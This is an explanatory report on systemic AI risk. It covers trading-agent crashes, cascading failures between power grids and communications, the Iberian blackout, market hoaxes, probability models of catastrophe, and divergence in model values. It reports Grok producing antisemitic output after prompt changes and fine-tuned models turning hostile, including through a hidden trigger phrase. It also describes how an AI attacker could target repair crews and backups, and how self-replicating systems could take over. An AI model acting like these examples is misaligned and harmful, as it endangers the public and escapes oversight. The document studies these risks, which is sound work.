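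The Bank of England has explored "kill switches" for trading agents (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026). Such a switch would have saved Knight hundreds of millions of dollars. Used across the whole market, it could do harm, because it would also stop agents that were still buying. The automated traders that withdrew in 2010 made the fall worse for the same reason.

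Exchanges can also cancel trades. After the flash crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. Cancellations can correct obvious errors but cannot undo a panic, because a fund that sold at a low price to raise money it needed made a genuine sale. They also shift losses from one party to another. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, so Knight had to bear most of the losses from its mistake, and the investors on the other side could trust that their trades would stand.

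Central banks' strongest tool against a financial crisis is their ability to create money and lend it to any sound bank that is short of cash. They can also buy bonds when nobody else will, as the Bank of England did in 2022. But their staff need time to decide which banks are sound. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England is worried about AI agents that move customers' savings automatically. If customers with £15 billion at one bank all used agents that reacted to a rumour within ten minutes, the money could be gone before the bank's directors could meet. Some banks have restricted outside agents' access to their customers' accounts.

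These defences make it unlikely that trading agents alone would cause a crisis at today's level of use. The risk would grow if agents took over a large share of government bond trading, where traders borrow heavily and trading halts are weak.

Researchers can study that possibility in advance. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are running Project Logos, which puts AI agents in charge of investments in a simulated market. The results would be more informative if the agents were the ones firms actually use. Regulators could privately show all of those agents the same prices and news, record when each would sell, and compare the results with those of human managers and older programs. If agents from different firms sold together no more often than people do, there would be much less reason to fear identical reactions. To look for collusion, regulators could add a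 trader that suddenly placed large orders and see whether the agents retaliated, as the simulated ones did.

Trading records from the next sharp fall in prices could show how much of the selling came from AI agents and whether they kept selling after other investors had stopped. Regulators can measure this only if firms label their agents' orders, and the Bank has pointed out that firms still need ways to establish which system started a transaction and on whose authority.

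## Whether failures would spread from one system to the next

In Landymore's account of Hinton's forecast, a brownout brings down the world financial system. If failures spread that easily, an attacker could bring down finance by disabling the grid, without breaking into any bank. If they rarely spread, the attacker would have to defeat the defences of power, finance and elections separately.

### How two networks can collapse together

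Power stations rely on communications equipment for control signals, and that equipment relies on electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, built a mathematical model of this mutual dependence. The model pairs each node in one network with a node in the other, and if either node fails, so does its partner. A node also fails when it loses its connection to the largest working group in its own network, because the model assumes that small fragments cannot function alone.

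An invented country with seven towns shows how failures could cascade. Each town has a power station and a control hub, which depend on each other. Power lines connect the stations in a ring, in order from town 1 to town 7 and back to town 1. Data cables connect the hubs in a different layout: hub 1 to hubs 2 and 4, hub 2 to hubs 5 and 6, and hub 3 to hubs 6 and 7. The cascade starts when station 1 burns down.

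| Step | What happens | Towns still working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Station 1 fails, so hub 1 has no electricity | 6 |
| 2 | Hub 4 loses its only cable, which ran to hub 1, so station 4 gets no control signals | 5 |
| 3 | Without stations 1 and 4, the ring breaks in two, and the smaller piece (towns 2 and 3) fails | 3 |
| 4 | Hubs 5, 6 and 7 had cables only to hubs 2 and 3, so they lose contact with each other and fail | 0 |

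If the two networks had not depended on each other, the country would have lost one power station in the fire, or two hubs if hub 1 had failed.

In large networks with random links, the outcome depends on how many nodes fail at the start. Suppose each node has four links on average. A single network shrinks gradually as nodes fail, and keeps a large connected group until 75% of them have failed. According to thresholds that Buldyrev and colleagues derived in a 2009 preprint, two interdependent networks collapse completely once about 39% of the nodes in one of them fail. At that point, the share of nodes still working in each network drops from 31% to almost none. A single network with the same initial damage would still have about 54% of its nodes working.

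Highly connected hubs make a single network sturdier but make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. *Interdependent networks* (2010) shows that if the two are coupled weakly enough, they collapse gradually, as a single network does.

Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated their model with the Italian blackout of September 2003. In their account, failing power stations shut down parts of the internet, and the loss of communications then shut down more stations. But their simulation assigned every internet server to the nearest power station, which may not have been the one that supplied it. The simulation is therefore weaker evidence about the 2003 blackout itself than about how such a blackout could spread.

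### Backups and repair crews

A battery at hub 1 would have stopped the seven-town cascade at the first step, and most modern grid control systems have such batteries. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) object in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* that Buldyrev's model also leaves out how communications help contain failures. When a real power line fails, its electricity shifts to other lines and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. A control centre that can see the overload can cut supply or demand before the next line fails.

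Korkali and colleagues simulated the Polish grid as a network of 2,383 nodes. They disabled 5% of the nodes at random and varied how many nodes had a connection to the communications network. More connections made the grid sturdier, both when communications had reliable batteries and when local power cuts could knock out communications. More connections did harm only in an extreme version where generators and customers dropped off the grid as soon as their communications failed. Engineers design systems to avoid this.

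This is a strong objection to using the simple model for electricity and communications, but it does not show that grids are safe. The Polish grid was much more fragile in the realistic simulation than in a simple model of contagion. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), adding some connections between two grids cut one grid's chance of a large cascade by 70%, because its neighbour could absorb extra load, but adding too many exposed each grid to the other's failures.

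*Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, 2015) adds repairs to Buldyrev's model. Repair crews work at the edge of the surviving network, where they can bring in equipment and connect repaired nodes to working ones. Both networks recover completely if each repair has a high enough chance of success, and collapse completely if not. When the initial damage is severe enough, they collapse even if every repair succeeds.

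Real crews do not work in rounds between failures, so a government cannot use these thresholds to decide how many engineers to hire. The model does show why a capable attacker might target repair crews, their radios or spare parts before attacking more substations. Nodes in Buldyrev's model fail at random, whereas a superintelligent system could choose to attack the most important ones.

### What the Iberian blackout spread to

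The electricity systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds on 28 April 2025. Restoring them took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to a combination of faults inside the power system, including oscillations, poor voltage control and generators disconnecting.

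Phone networks failed next, as their backup power ran out. At the worst point, more than half of mobile users across large areas of Spain had no signal (Kehoe, *How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse*, 2025). In Portugal more than a third had no service, but the operator with the most robust backup power did much better than the others (Kehoe, *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, 2025). Emergency calls from landlines became very difficult, but calls still got through wherever at least one mobile network survived (Lusa, *Portugal*, 2025). The core of the internet kept running on generators and batteries. The Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out* shows that traffic fell only to its usual overnight level.

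The blackout severely disrupted payments in shops but only slightly disrupted those between banks. Cremades, Esandi and Pérez (2025), in *The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain's Payment Systems*, compared that Monday with a similar one three weeks earlier. Card spending after noon fell by 55%, from €757 million to €340 million, and payments through the phone app Bizum fell by more than 75%. Cash withdrawals fell by 34% because fewer than 4% of cash machines had backup power. Small shops lost over 80% of their card payments at the worst moments. Large shops did better because more of them had generators and some could take card payments offline, using a chip that approves purchases without contacting the bank.

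Meanwhile, the systems that settle payments and securities trades between banks worked normally. The computers for TARGET, the euro area's main settlement system, are in Italy and Germany, and Spain's securities settlement systems switched to contingency plans. Customers made up for some of the lost business over the next two days, when cash withdrawals were more than double their usual level. González Constán (2026) reports in *How do we pay when the power goes out?* that banks and cash transport companies collected 15% more cash from the central bank than on the same days a year earlier.

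The blackout is good evidence that a power failure quickly disrupts communications and shopping. It is also evidence that a blackout of this length would not cause a financial crisis, because people still had their money even though they could not spend it for a day. The feedback in Buldyrev's model did not appear in this blackout either, since ENTSO-E lists no communications or payment failures among the causes.

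A longer outage could turn out differently, because many of the backups that contained the damage in 2025 would be empty after a week without electricity. A shop's card terminal lasts about 24 hours in average use, and a cash machine with a generator lasts up to 96 hours without refuelling. In many areas, communications did not return until two hours after the power did, a delay that would matter more if repair crews needed to communicate.

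### False reports and share prices

False news can affect financial markets faster than a power cut can. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell about 1% within minutes, and companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost around $136 billion in value. The news agency and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes.

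On 22 May 2023, a fake image of smoke beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Experts thought AI had probably produced it. The S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3%, then recovered after the local fire department said there had been no explosion. The 2013 hoax used no AI but moved prices further, probably because it came from the account of a news agency that traders trusted. Access to a credible account may therefore be more useful to an attacker than a realistic picture.

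Neither hoax caused a bank failure or a lasting fall in prices. Reporters could check both buildings immediately, and the companies whose shares fell were worth as much as before. A rumour that a bank had hidden losses would be harder to disprove, and might last long enough to start the forced sales and withdrawals that turn a loss into a crisis. A hoax during a blackout would also be more dangerous, because official denials might not reach people without a phone signal.

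### Power cuts and voting

The Iberian blackout came three weeks before a parliamentary election in Portugal, on the last day for prisoners and hospital patients to register for early voting. The Portuguese government's *Prazo de inscrição nas modalidades de voto antecipado para presos e doentes* (2025) says that the registration website worked all day, but that the loss of power and communications might have kept people from using it. Officials extended the deadline by one day.

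A storm in Dallas in May 2024 did more direct damage because it struck on the day of a primary runoff. More than 100 polling places, over a third of the county's total, lost electricity, internet access or both. The local Democratic and Republican parties together asked for longer voting hours (Torralva, *Democrats, Republicans Lock Arms to Extend Polling Hours After Election Day Storms*, 2024). Hurricane Sandy cut power across several American states shortly before the 2012 presidential election, so election officials planned for alternative polling places and extended hours, according to the National Association of Secretaries of State's *Report of the Task Force on Emergency Preparedness for Elections* (2025).

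Officials in both Dallas and Portugal limited the harm by giving voters more time, and neither case shows that a power failure changed a result. Extra time would help less if an attacker cut power only in one party's strongholds during a close national election. Some voters would not come back, and the losing side could reasonably dispute the result.

### How coupling changes the probabilities

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the links between domains matter. The argument about superintelligence has three conditions that apply to every domain: someone builds the system, its goals or user are harmful, and nobody shuts it down. Each domain adds two more conditions, that the system has access and that people cannot repair the damage in time.

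Suppose each condition has a 0.7 chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The three shared conditions then have a 0.7³ = 0.34 chance of all holding. Once they do, the chance of serious harm in any one domain is 0.7² = 0.49. If the domains are otherwise independent, the results are:

harm in at least one domain = 0.343 × (1 − 0.51³) = 0.30

harm in all three domains = 0.343 × 0.49³ = 0.04

Now suppose that each domain that fails has some chance of bringing down each of the others.

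| Chance that a failed domain brings down another | Harm in at least one domain | Harm in all three domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Coupling makes it up to seven times more likely that all three domains are harmed. It doesn't change the chance that at least one is harmed, because coupling can only spread a failure that has already started in one domain.

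Domains can also fail together without one failure causing another. If a single ability, such as breaking into any computer, determined the outcome in every domain, either all three would fail or none would. The chance of harm in all three would be 0.343 × 0.49 = 0.17, and the chance of harm in at least one would fall from 0.30 to the same 0.17. Backup power for banks would do little about such correlated failures, because the banks themselves would be under attack.

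Nobody has measured any of the probabilities, so these figures are not forecasts. If every condition had a chance of 0.5, the chance of harm in all three independent domains would be 0.002, and at 0.9 it would be 0.39. Splitting "builds the system" into two conditions and giving each a chance of 0.7 would cut every result by 30% without adding any new evidence. The calculation also leaves out accidents and misuse involving ordinary AI.

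### Published models of paths to catastrophe

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI uses the same kind of multiplication. He gave his six premises probabilities between 40% and 95%, which multiplied to about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Because he states each probability, critics can see which premise to dispute. But the premises lead to a single outcome, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, so his estimate doesn't cover whether a blackout would spread to banks.

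*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) presents flowcharts, without probabilities, for six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. Each flowchart traces a path from a hazard, such as a model with dangerous abilities, through an event to the resulting harm. Chin treats the use of AI to make and release a biological weapon as a linear path, in which one step leads directly to the next. On non-linear paths, small failures interact and feed back on one another. Chin takes this idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that such accidents are normal in complex, tightly connected systems.

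The flowcharts are more useful than a single percentage for deciding where to intervene, but they cannot show which path is most likely. Carlsmith's method suits linear paths, and neither method estimates how strongly one failure causes another. Network simulations like Korkali's come closer to estimating this for electricity and communications, but they don't model an AI attacker, voters or bank customers.

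Earlier papers also differ on which risks to prioritize. Chin cites one that models paths to a superintelligence catastrophe and recommends making that risk a major research priority, and another that recommends spending the money on the risks of more limited software instead.

### Measuring how strongly failures spread

A joint exercise could measure the links. Organisers could cut the mains electricity supplying test copies of a phone network, a payment system and an election office for three days, long enough to empty most batteries, and record when and why each one failed. Meanwhile, grid engineers would restart a simulated power system, once with working phones and once without. If the restart took 16 hours with phones and three days without them, communications failures would be feeding back into the grid, as in Buldyrev's model. If it took about 16 hours both times, that feedback would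 be weak.

Real incidents could provide further evidence if companies and officials recorded them consistently. Ballotpedia's *Election irregularities in the United States, 2018-2024* had collected 59 reports of disruption and delay by February 2026, but it relies on news stories and readers' submissions and does not claim to be complete. A better record would cover every regional power cut longer than 12 hours and note whether banks then needed emergency help. If 10 of 20 such power cuts led to banks needing that help, the chance of a failure spreading from power to finance would be about 0.5. If none of the 20 did, the chance would probably be below 0.14.

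Most of those power cuts would have ordinary causes, such as storms or faulty equipment, which do not target a bank's backup generators. Organisers could therefore repeat the joint exercise with an AI attacker that tried to disable the backups before cutting the power. If the payment system failed within hours with the attacker but had lasted for days without it, past blackouts would be a poor basis for predicting the effects of an AI attack.

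## Whether differently instructed systems have diverged so far

Developers have trained models on different specifications for several years, so if different instructions make values diverge, the effect should already appear in existing models. These models do give different answers when values conflict, and xAI changed its chatbot's politics within weeks by editing a system prompt. But some measurements suggest that more capable models have more similar preferences. Answers also vary so much with the wording of a question that part of any measured difference is noise.

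### Grok's changed instructions

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, is the clearest example of new instructions changing how a system behaves in public. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific answer on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). For a few hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI fixed the prompt the same day. It promised to publish its system prompts and to stop staff from editing them without a review.

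In the second and worse episode, an update on the night of 7 July accidentally restored some old instructions, according to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The instructions told Grok to reply like a human, reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not fear offending people who are politically correct. The next day Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about a user's surname. xAI disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours, then found the lines responsible by removing parts of the prompt and testing the results.

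Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) points to a different line in Grok's prompt, added the weekend before, which told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line on 8 July, but a week later it restored a prompt that allowed such answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

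None of these lines mentioned Hitler. Some of the online text in training data is extremist, and a few words about tone were apparently enough to make the model produce similar text. It is therefore hard to predict from the wording of two prompts how differently a model will behave under them.

The New York Times measured the effect of the prompts more systematically by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third. A business version of Grok that ran without these prompts gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The comparison is good evidence that instructions alone can make a system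 behave differently. It also shows that instructions are imprecise, since the new prompts made some answers more progressive even though Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke".

An owner's opinions can also influence a model that hasn't been instructed to follow them. When users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject to match the company's view. xAI then added a line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis (Willison, 2025).

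### What models choose when two values conflict

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues published the largest comparison of developers' models, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, in late 2025. They started with 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in real conversations with Claude, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests that set one value against the other. The models then rewrote each request so that the user pushed hard for one value. In one rewritten request, a manager about to face the board demands a paragraph promising that cloud computing will halve IT costs, with no caveats.

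Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a range of possible replies, from one that strongly opposed the value (0) to one that strongly favoured it (6). An automated process then matched each real reply to the closest of these. The researchers measured disagreement as

disagreement = the larger of the two standard deviations of the models' scores, one for each value

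and counted 1.5 or more as high. If six models scored 5 and the other six scored 2, the disagreement would be exactly 1.5. If eleven models agreed and one differed by three points, it would be only 0.83, so a single moderate dissenter is not enough.

Of 300,000 distinct scenarios, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 produced significant disagreement across most of the models. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult and favoured those that divided the models, so these figures do not measure how often models disagree in ordinary use.

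Where the models disagreed, Claude models most often displayed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI's models efficiency and professional excellence, and Gemini emotional depth. Grok is harder to place because the paper's detailed results group it with Gemini, but the introduction groups it with OpenAI's models. Some values varied between models with no clear division between companies. "Business effectiveness", for example, appeared 4.5 times as often in some models' replies as in others'.

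Models from the same company also disagreed. OpenAI trains o3 and o4-mini to follow the same specification, but they differed by at least three points on almost 22,000 scenarios. Different specifications therefore cannot explain all the disagreement between companies. Models with the same specification can disagree partly because it leaves many choices open. In a scenario about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one OpenAI model stressed social equity and another stressed the market.

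Three of the twelve models, acting as judges, differed in how they interpreted OpenAI's specification. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of replies. For example, when a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, an OpenAI model supplied one. o3 rated the reply as compliant because the course contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it as breaking the rule on factual accuracy because it left out two well-established theories. Companies could therefore adopt identical specifications and still produce models that behave differently.

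### One voter's request under three companies' rules

In another stress-test request, an undecided voter asked which presidential candidate to choose, with one-sided reasons and no mention of the other candidates. GPT-4.1 answered "Vote for Joe Biden" and Grok 4 answered "Vote for Kamala Harris". Zhang and colleagues considered Grok's answer a clear case of misalignment.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that, under its specification, the model should avoid steering users with an agenda. But users can override many of the specification's defaults, and *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "assume an objective point of view" among those they can change. A voter who asks for a one-sided case has arguably changed that default. A model could then write the best argument for a candidate the voter named, but it would be much harder to justify choosing the candidate for the voter.

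Anthropic's constitution, its equivalent of a model specification, relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's new constitution* describes guidance for weighing other values against helpfulness to Anthropic, to the businesses that build on Claude and to users. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and be as reticent as a civil servant about its own views, although a business can adjust this. If asked to choose between the candidates, Claude should therefore decline and offer to compare them.

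xAI's published instructions were less restrictive. After the July 2025 episode, they told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values", to avoid merely echoing consensus views and to assume that the media are biased, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. A model could follow all of that and still recommend a candidate. These were also system prompts, which xAI rewrote several times in one month, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic use their documents in training.

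Two of the three companies want roughly the same answer, and the published rules differ less than the companies' public images might suggest. The models' answers did not closely match the rules or the owners' politics. GPT-4.1 chose a candidate despite OpenAI's rule against having an agenda, and Grok 4 recommended Donald Trump's opponent, although Musk had backed Trump.

### Political figures in six languages

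*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) used a different method and did find that models tend to reflect where they come from. The researchers had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the official languages of the United Nations. The first prompt was a plain request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model read the description and rated how favourable its writer probably was towards Snowden. The researchers had labelled each figure with political positions, so they could compare how favourably each model described, for example, environmentalists or nationalists.

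American models answering in English were more favourable towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable towards Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with progressive values, while xAI's Grok was relatively favourable towards those associated with national sovereignty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's model favoured sustainability and disadvantaged groups more than Baidu's did.

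Language had a separate effect, as the same model assessed political figures differently when it answered in another language. Chinese and English speakers using that model may therefore encounter different political views, which makes it hard to say that the model has a single set of values.

Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes. Developers may have made deliberate choices, but training data could have the same effect without anyone writing an instruction. Training collections include text scripted by the Chinese state, and extra training on such text makes an open model more positive about China's leaders. Differences in ability may also contribute. The two Arabic-oriented models were furthest from the rest, but they were also small, with 30 billion and 9 billion weights, compared with 405 billion for the largest model in the study.

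### Agents that copy the most successful

Values could also change as developers and users keep the systems that do well and replace the others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, built a small version of this process. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, started with 10 units each and met in pairs. One agent in each pair could give units to the other, which received double the amount. All the agents would grow rich if everyone gave generously, but each did best by keeping its own units while others gave. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' advice. The experiment ran for ten generations.

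| Model | Result over ten generations, in five runs |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cooperation grew in three runs and failed to develop in two |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Results varied, and cooperation sometimes rose and then collapsed |
| GPT-4o | Average wealth fell slightly in all five |

When a new rule let agents pay to destroy each other's units, Gemini agents did so in 14% of encounters and became poorer, while Claude agents did so in fewer than 0.1% and became richer.

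The two failed Claude runs used the same model and instructions as the three successful ones. The first generation gave away an average of 44% and 47% of its units in the failed runs, compared with 50% to 54% in the successful ones. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but they suggest that identical systems with identical instructions can develop different customs by chance.

It is less certain that selection caused the changes. New Claude agents may have written more generous strategies than the ones they read, and new GPT-4o agents less generous ones, regardless of which agents survived. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a comparison group without selection to separate the two explanations. Vallinder and Hughes also never mixed different models in one group, although real markets would. Their experiment makes drift plausible, but only the written strategies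 changed, not the models' weights.

### Signs that models are becoming more alike

The best evidence for convergence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which each model would prefer. From the answers they estimated an average score, μ, and a spread, σ, for every outcome. The chance that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

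P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x scores 1, y scores 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more consistent its preferences are.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios of outcomes formed a loop, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The scores that different models gave to outcomes also became more similar as the models did better on a test of general knowledge, even across companies. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models were trained on overlapping text.

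Some of this convergence could come from better measurement. A model that answers erratically will look unlike every other model, even if its underlying preferences are the same. If reliability is the share of the variation in a model's scores that is not noise, the effect is roughly

measured similarity = underlying similarity × √(reliability of model 1 × reliability of model 2)

Suppose two pairs of models both have an underlying similarity of 0.8. If the small models in the first pair each have a reliability of 0.4, their measured similarity is 0.32. If the large models in the second pair each have a reliability of 0.9, theirs is 0.72. Measured similarity more than doubles, although the underlying preferences are equally close. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models answer more consistently, so higher reliability is a serious alternative explanation for at least part of the trend.

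When the researchers plotted the models beside politicians on 150 American policy proposals, the models clustered closely together, towards the left. This can be consistent with Buyl's results, because Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average attitude that the models shared, leaving only their differences. Gemini and Grok can be at opposite ends of the models' range even if that range is narrow compared with the distance between Republicans and Democrats. However, a language model imitated the politicians in the comparison, and its imitations may be more extreme than the real people.

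Models also resemble one another in what they write and in how they fail. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers supposedly fell into just two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined the same answers in several ways and did not find two groups. They also objected to the original comparison with answers to unrelated prompts, since any two answers to the same question will share some features. Some extra similarity remained after they corrected for this, but they showed that different prompting could make the answers more varied, and they left open whether the hivemind is real.

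There is firmer evidence that different models make the same errors. In 2025, Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, random mistakes would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Shared errors can cause many systems to fail together, but they don't show that the systems share values. Two systems could misread a medical chart in the same way and still disagree about which patient to treat first.

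### Why a survey may not reveal a stable value

Most early studies gave models political questionnaires. Buyl and colleagues rejected this method because the answers change with the phrasing of a question and the order of the options, and because few users talk to a chatbot that way. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, adds that the questionnaires are themselves biased, and that a fixed list of answers hides subtler biases in ordinary replies.

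Careful design removes only some of these problems. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of outcomes in both orders, so a model that always picks option A will choose each outcome half the time and appear indifferent, although it may not have compared them at all. Forced choices can also reveal things that a direct question does not. By this method, GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, though it may deny this preference if asked. Neither result shows what the model would do if it allocated ambulances. When models could answer freely, the largest named the option with their highest measured score just over 60% of the time, so the scores are related to other behaviour, but only loosely.

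The grading models also have biases. In Buyl's study, each model rated its own descriptions, so a difference between two models could come from how they describe people or how they rate the descriptions. Having every model rate every description would separate these two effects. In the stress test, the list of values came from Claude's conversations and a Claude model wrote the scoring scale, which may have made some differences easier to detect than others.

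Models can also respond differently to a test because of a safeguard rather than their values. Claude 4 Opus refused some harmless biology requests that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, including one for a study plan in synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a separate filter that Anthropic attached to Opus. Someone who saw only the replies might conclude that Opus was more cautious by disposition, even though Anthropic could have changed its behaviour by switching off the filter.

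### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Training can change a model's behavior far beyond what the developer intended. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

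When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model wrote the same code but stayed well behaved on other subjects, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the hostile answers. The model seems to have learned from the first set of examples that it was the kind of assistant that deceives people. In another version, the hostile answers appeared only when a prompt contained a trigger phrase, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

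This strengthens the case for divergence in one respect, because two companies could fine-tune the same model for different narrow tasks, as the fictional energy supplier Brightwell did with its refund conversations, and end up with systems that differ on subjects neither company had considered. Models with similar preferences after the first stage of training may therefore have different ones as finished products. But even in Betley's experiment, most of the model's answers remained normal, and ordinary business data rarely consists of thousands of examples of sabotage.

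Broad effects can also be useful. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its political bias decreased, and the change carried over to scenarios outside the training examples. Developers could use such methods to make their models' values more similar or more different.

### What a repeated test could settle

It is well established that models behave differently when instructed differently. When reporters changed Grok's prompt, its answers changed. There is moderate evidence that training gives models different dispositions. Models from different companies make different choices under the same test conditions, but nobody has separated the effect of their specifications from that of training data, language and product filters. The evidence that models are drifting apart in a lasting way is weak. Nearly all these measurements cover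 a single moment and models that developers have since replaced, and the only trend across models, in Mazeika's study, is towards convergence. Betley's experiment shows that training can move a model away from human values, but this could happen to every company's models in the same way, so they would not necessarily diverge from each other.

An independent group could track divergence by putting the same value conflicts to every major model at each release. It would keep the questions secret so that developers could not train on them. It would ask each question in several wordings and languages, and with the options in both orders. Some questions would be practical tasks, such as dividing a hospital budget, that require the model to act instead of stating an opinion. The group would test each model first without a system prompt, then with two opposite ones. It would also put the questions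 to people in several countries, because models that agree with one another may still disagree with people.

Suppose one company's model favours the sickest patients in 60% of 400 budget decisions and a rival's does so in 50%. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 3.5 points, so a 10-point gap is probably real for those questions. But if rewording the questions moves each model's figure by 15 points, the gap is weak evidence of a stable difference in values. A gap that survives rewording would show divergence if it grew from 10 points to 25 over four generations of models, and convergence if it shrank to 3. Researchers would have to keep running the oldest models too, to check that a change in the grading had not produced the trend.

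Averages could still miss the rare disagreements that matter most when a powerful system searches through millions of plans. Zhang's method looks for the requests that divide models most sharply. Researchers could apply it to each new generation of models to see whether the worst disagreements were becoming more extreme even as the models agreed more often overall.

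## Whether a mix of values is more dangerous than one set

Evidence from tests that AI systems' values were drifting apart would be bad news only if a mix of values is more dangerous than one set. People with different values already share cities and trade with each other, and a single set of values in every machine would have its own dangers.

A multipolar outcome is a future with several very powerful AI systems, none dominant. The alternative is a singleton, one system or government that can overrule all others. Researchers disagree about which is safer. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, suggests that people are less likely to lose power in a multipolar world. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) examines failures among several AI systems but accepts the arguments that a single dominant AI is a more important source of existential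 risk.

### How competition could end badly

*Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists population growth among his concerns about multipolar outcomes. A million copies of a program that doubled every month would become four billion within a year. If every new copy received resources from a common pool, the systems most inclined to copy themselves would multiply until resources ran short and would outnumber the rest, whatever else they valued. Requiring each system to supply its copies from its own resources would avoid this. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a similar future in which AIs multiply up to the limit of the available energy and then undergo strong evolutionary selection.

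Andrew Critch imagines a slower failure in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, too fast for regulators to follow. Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose business to more lenient countries. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't. Critch argues that correcting one company would achieve little, because another would take its place.

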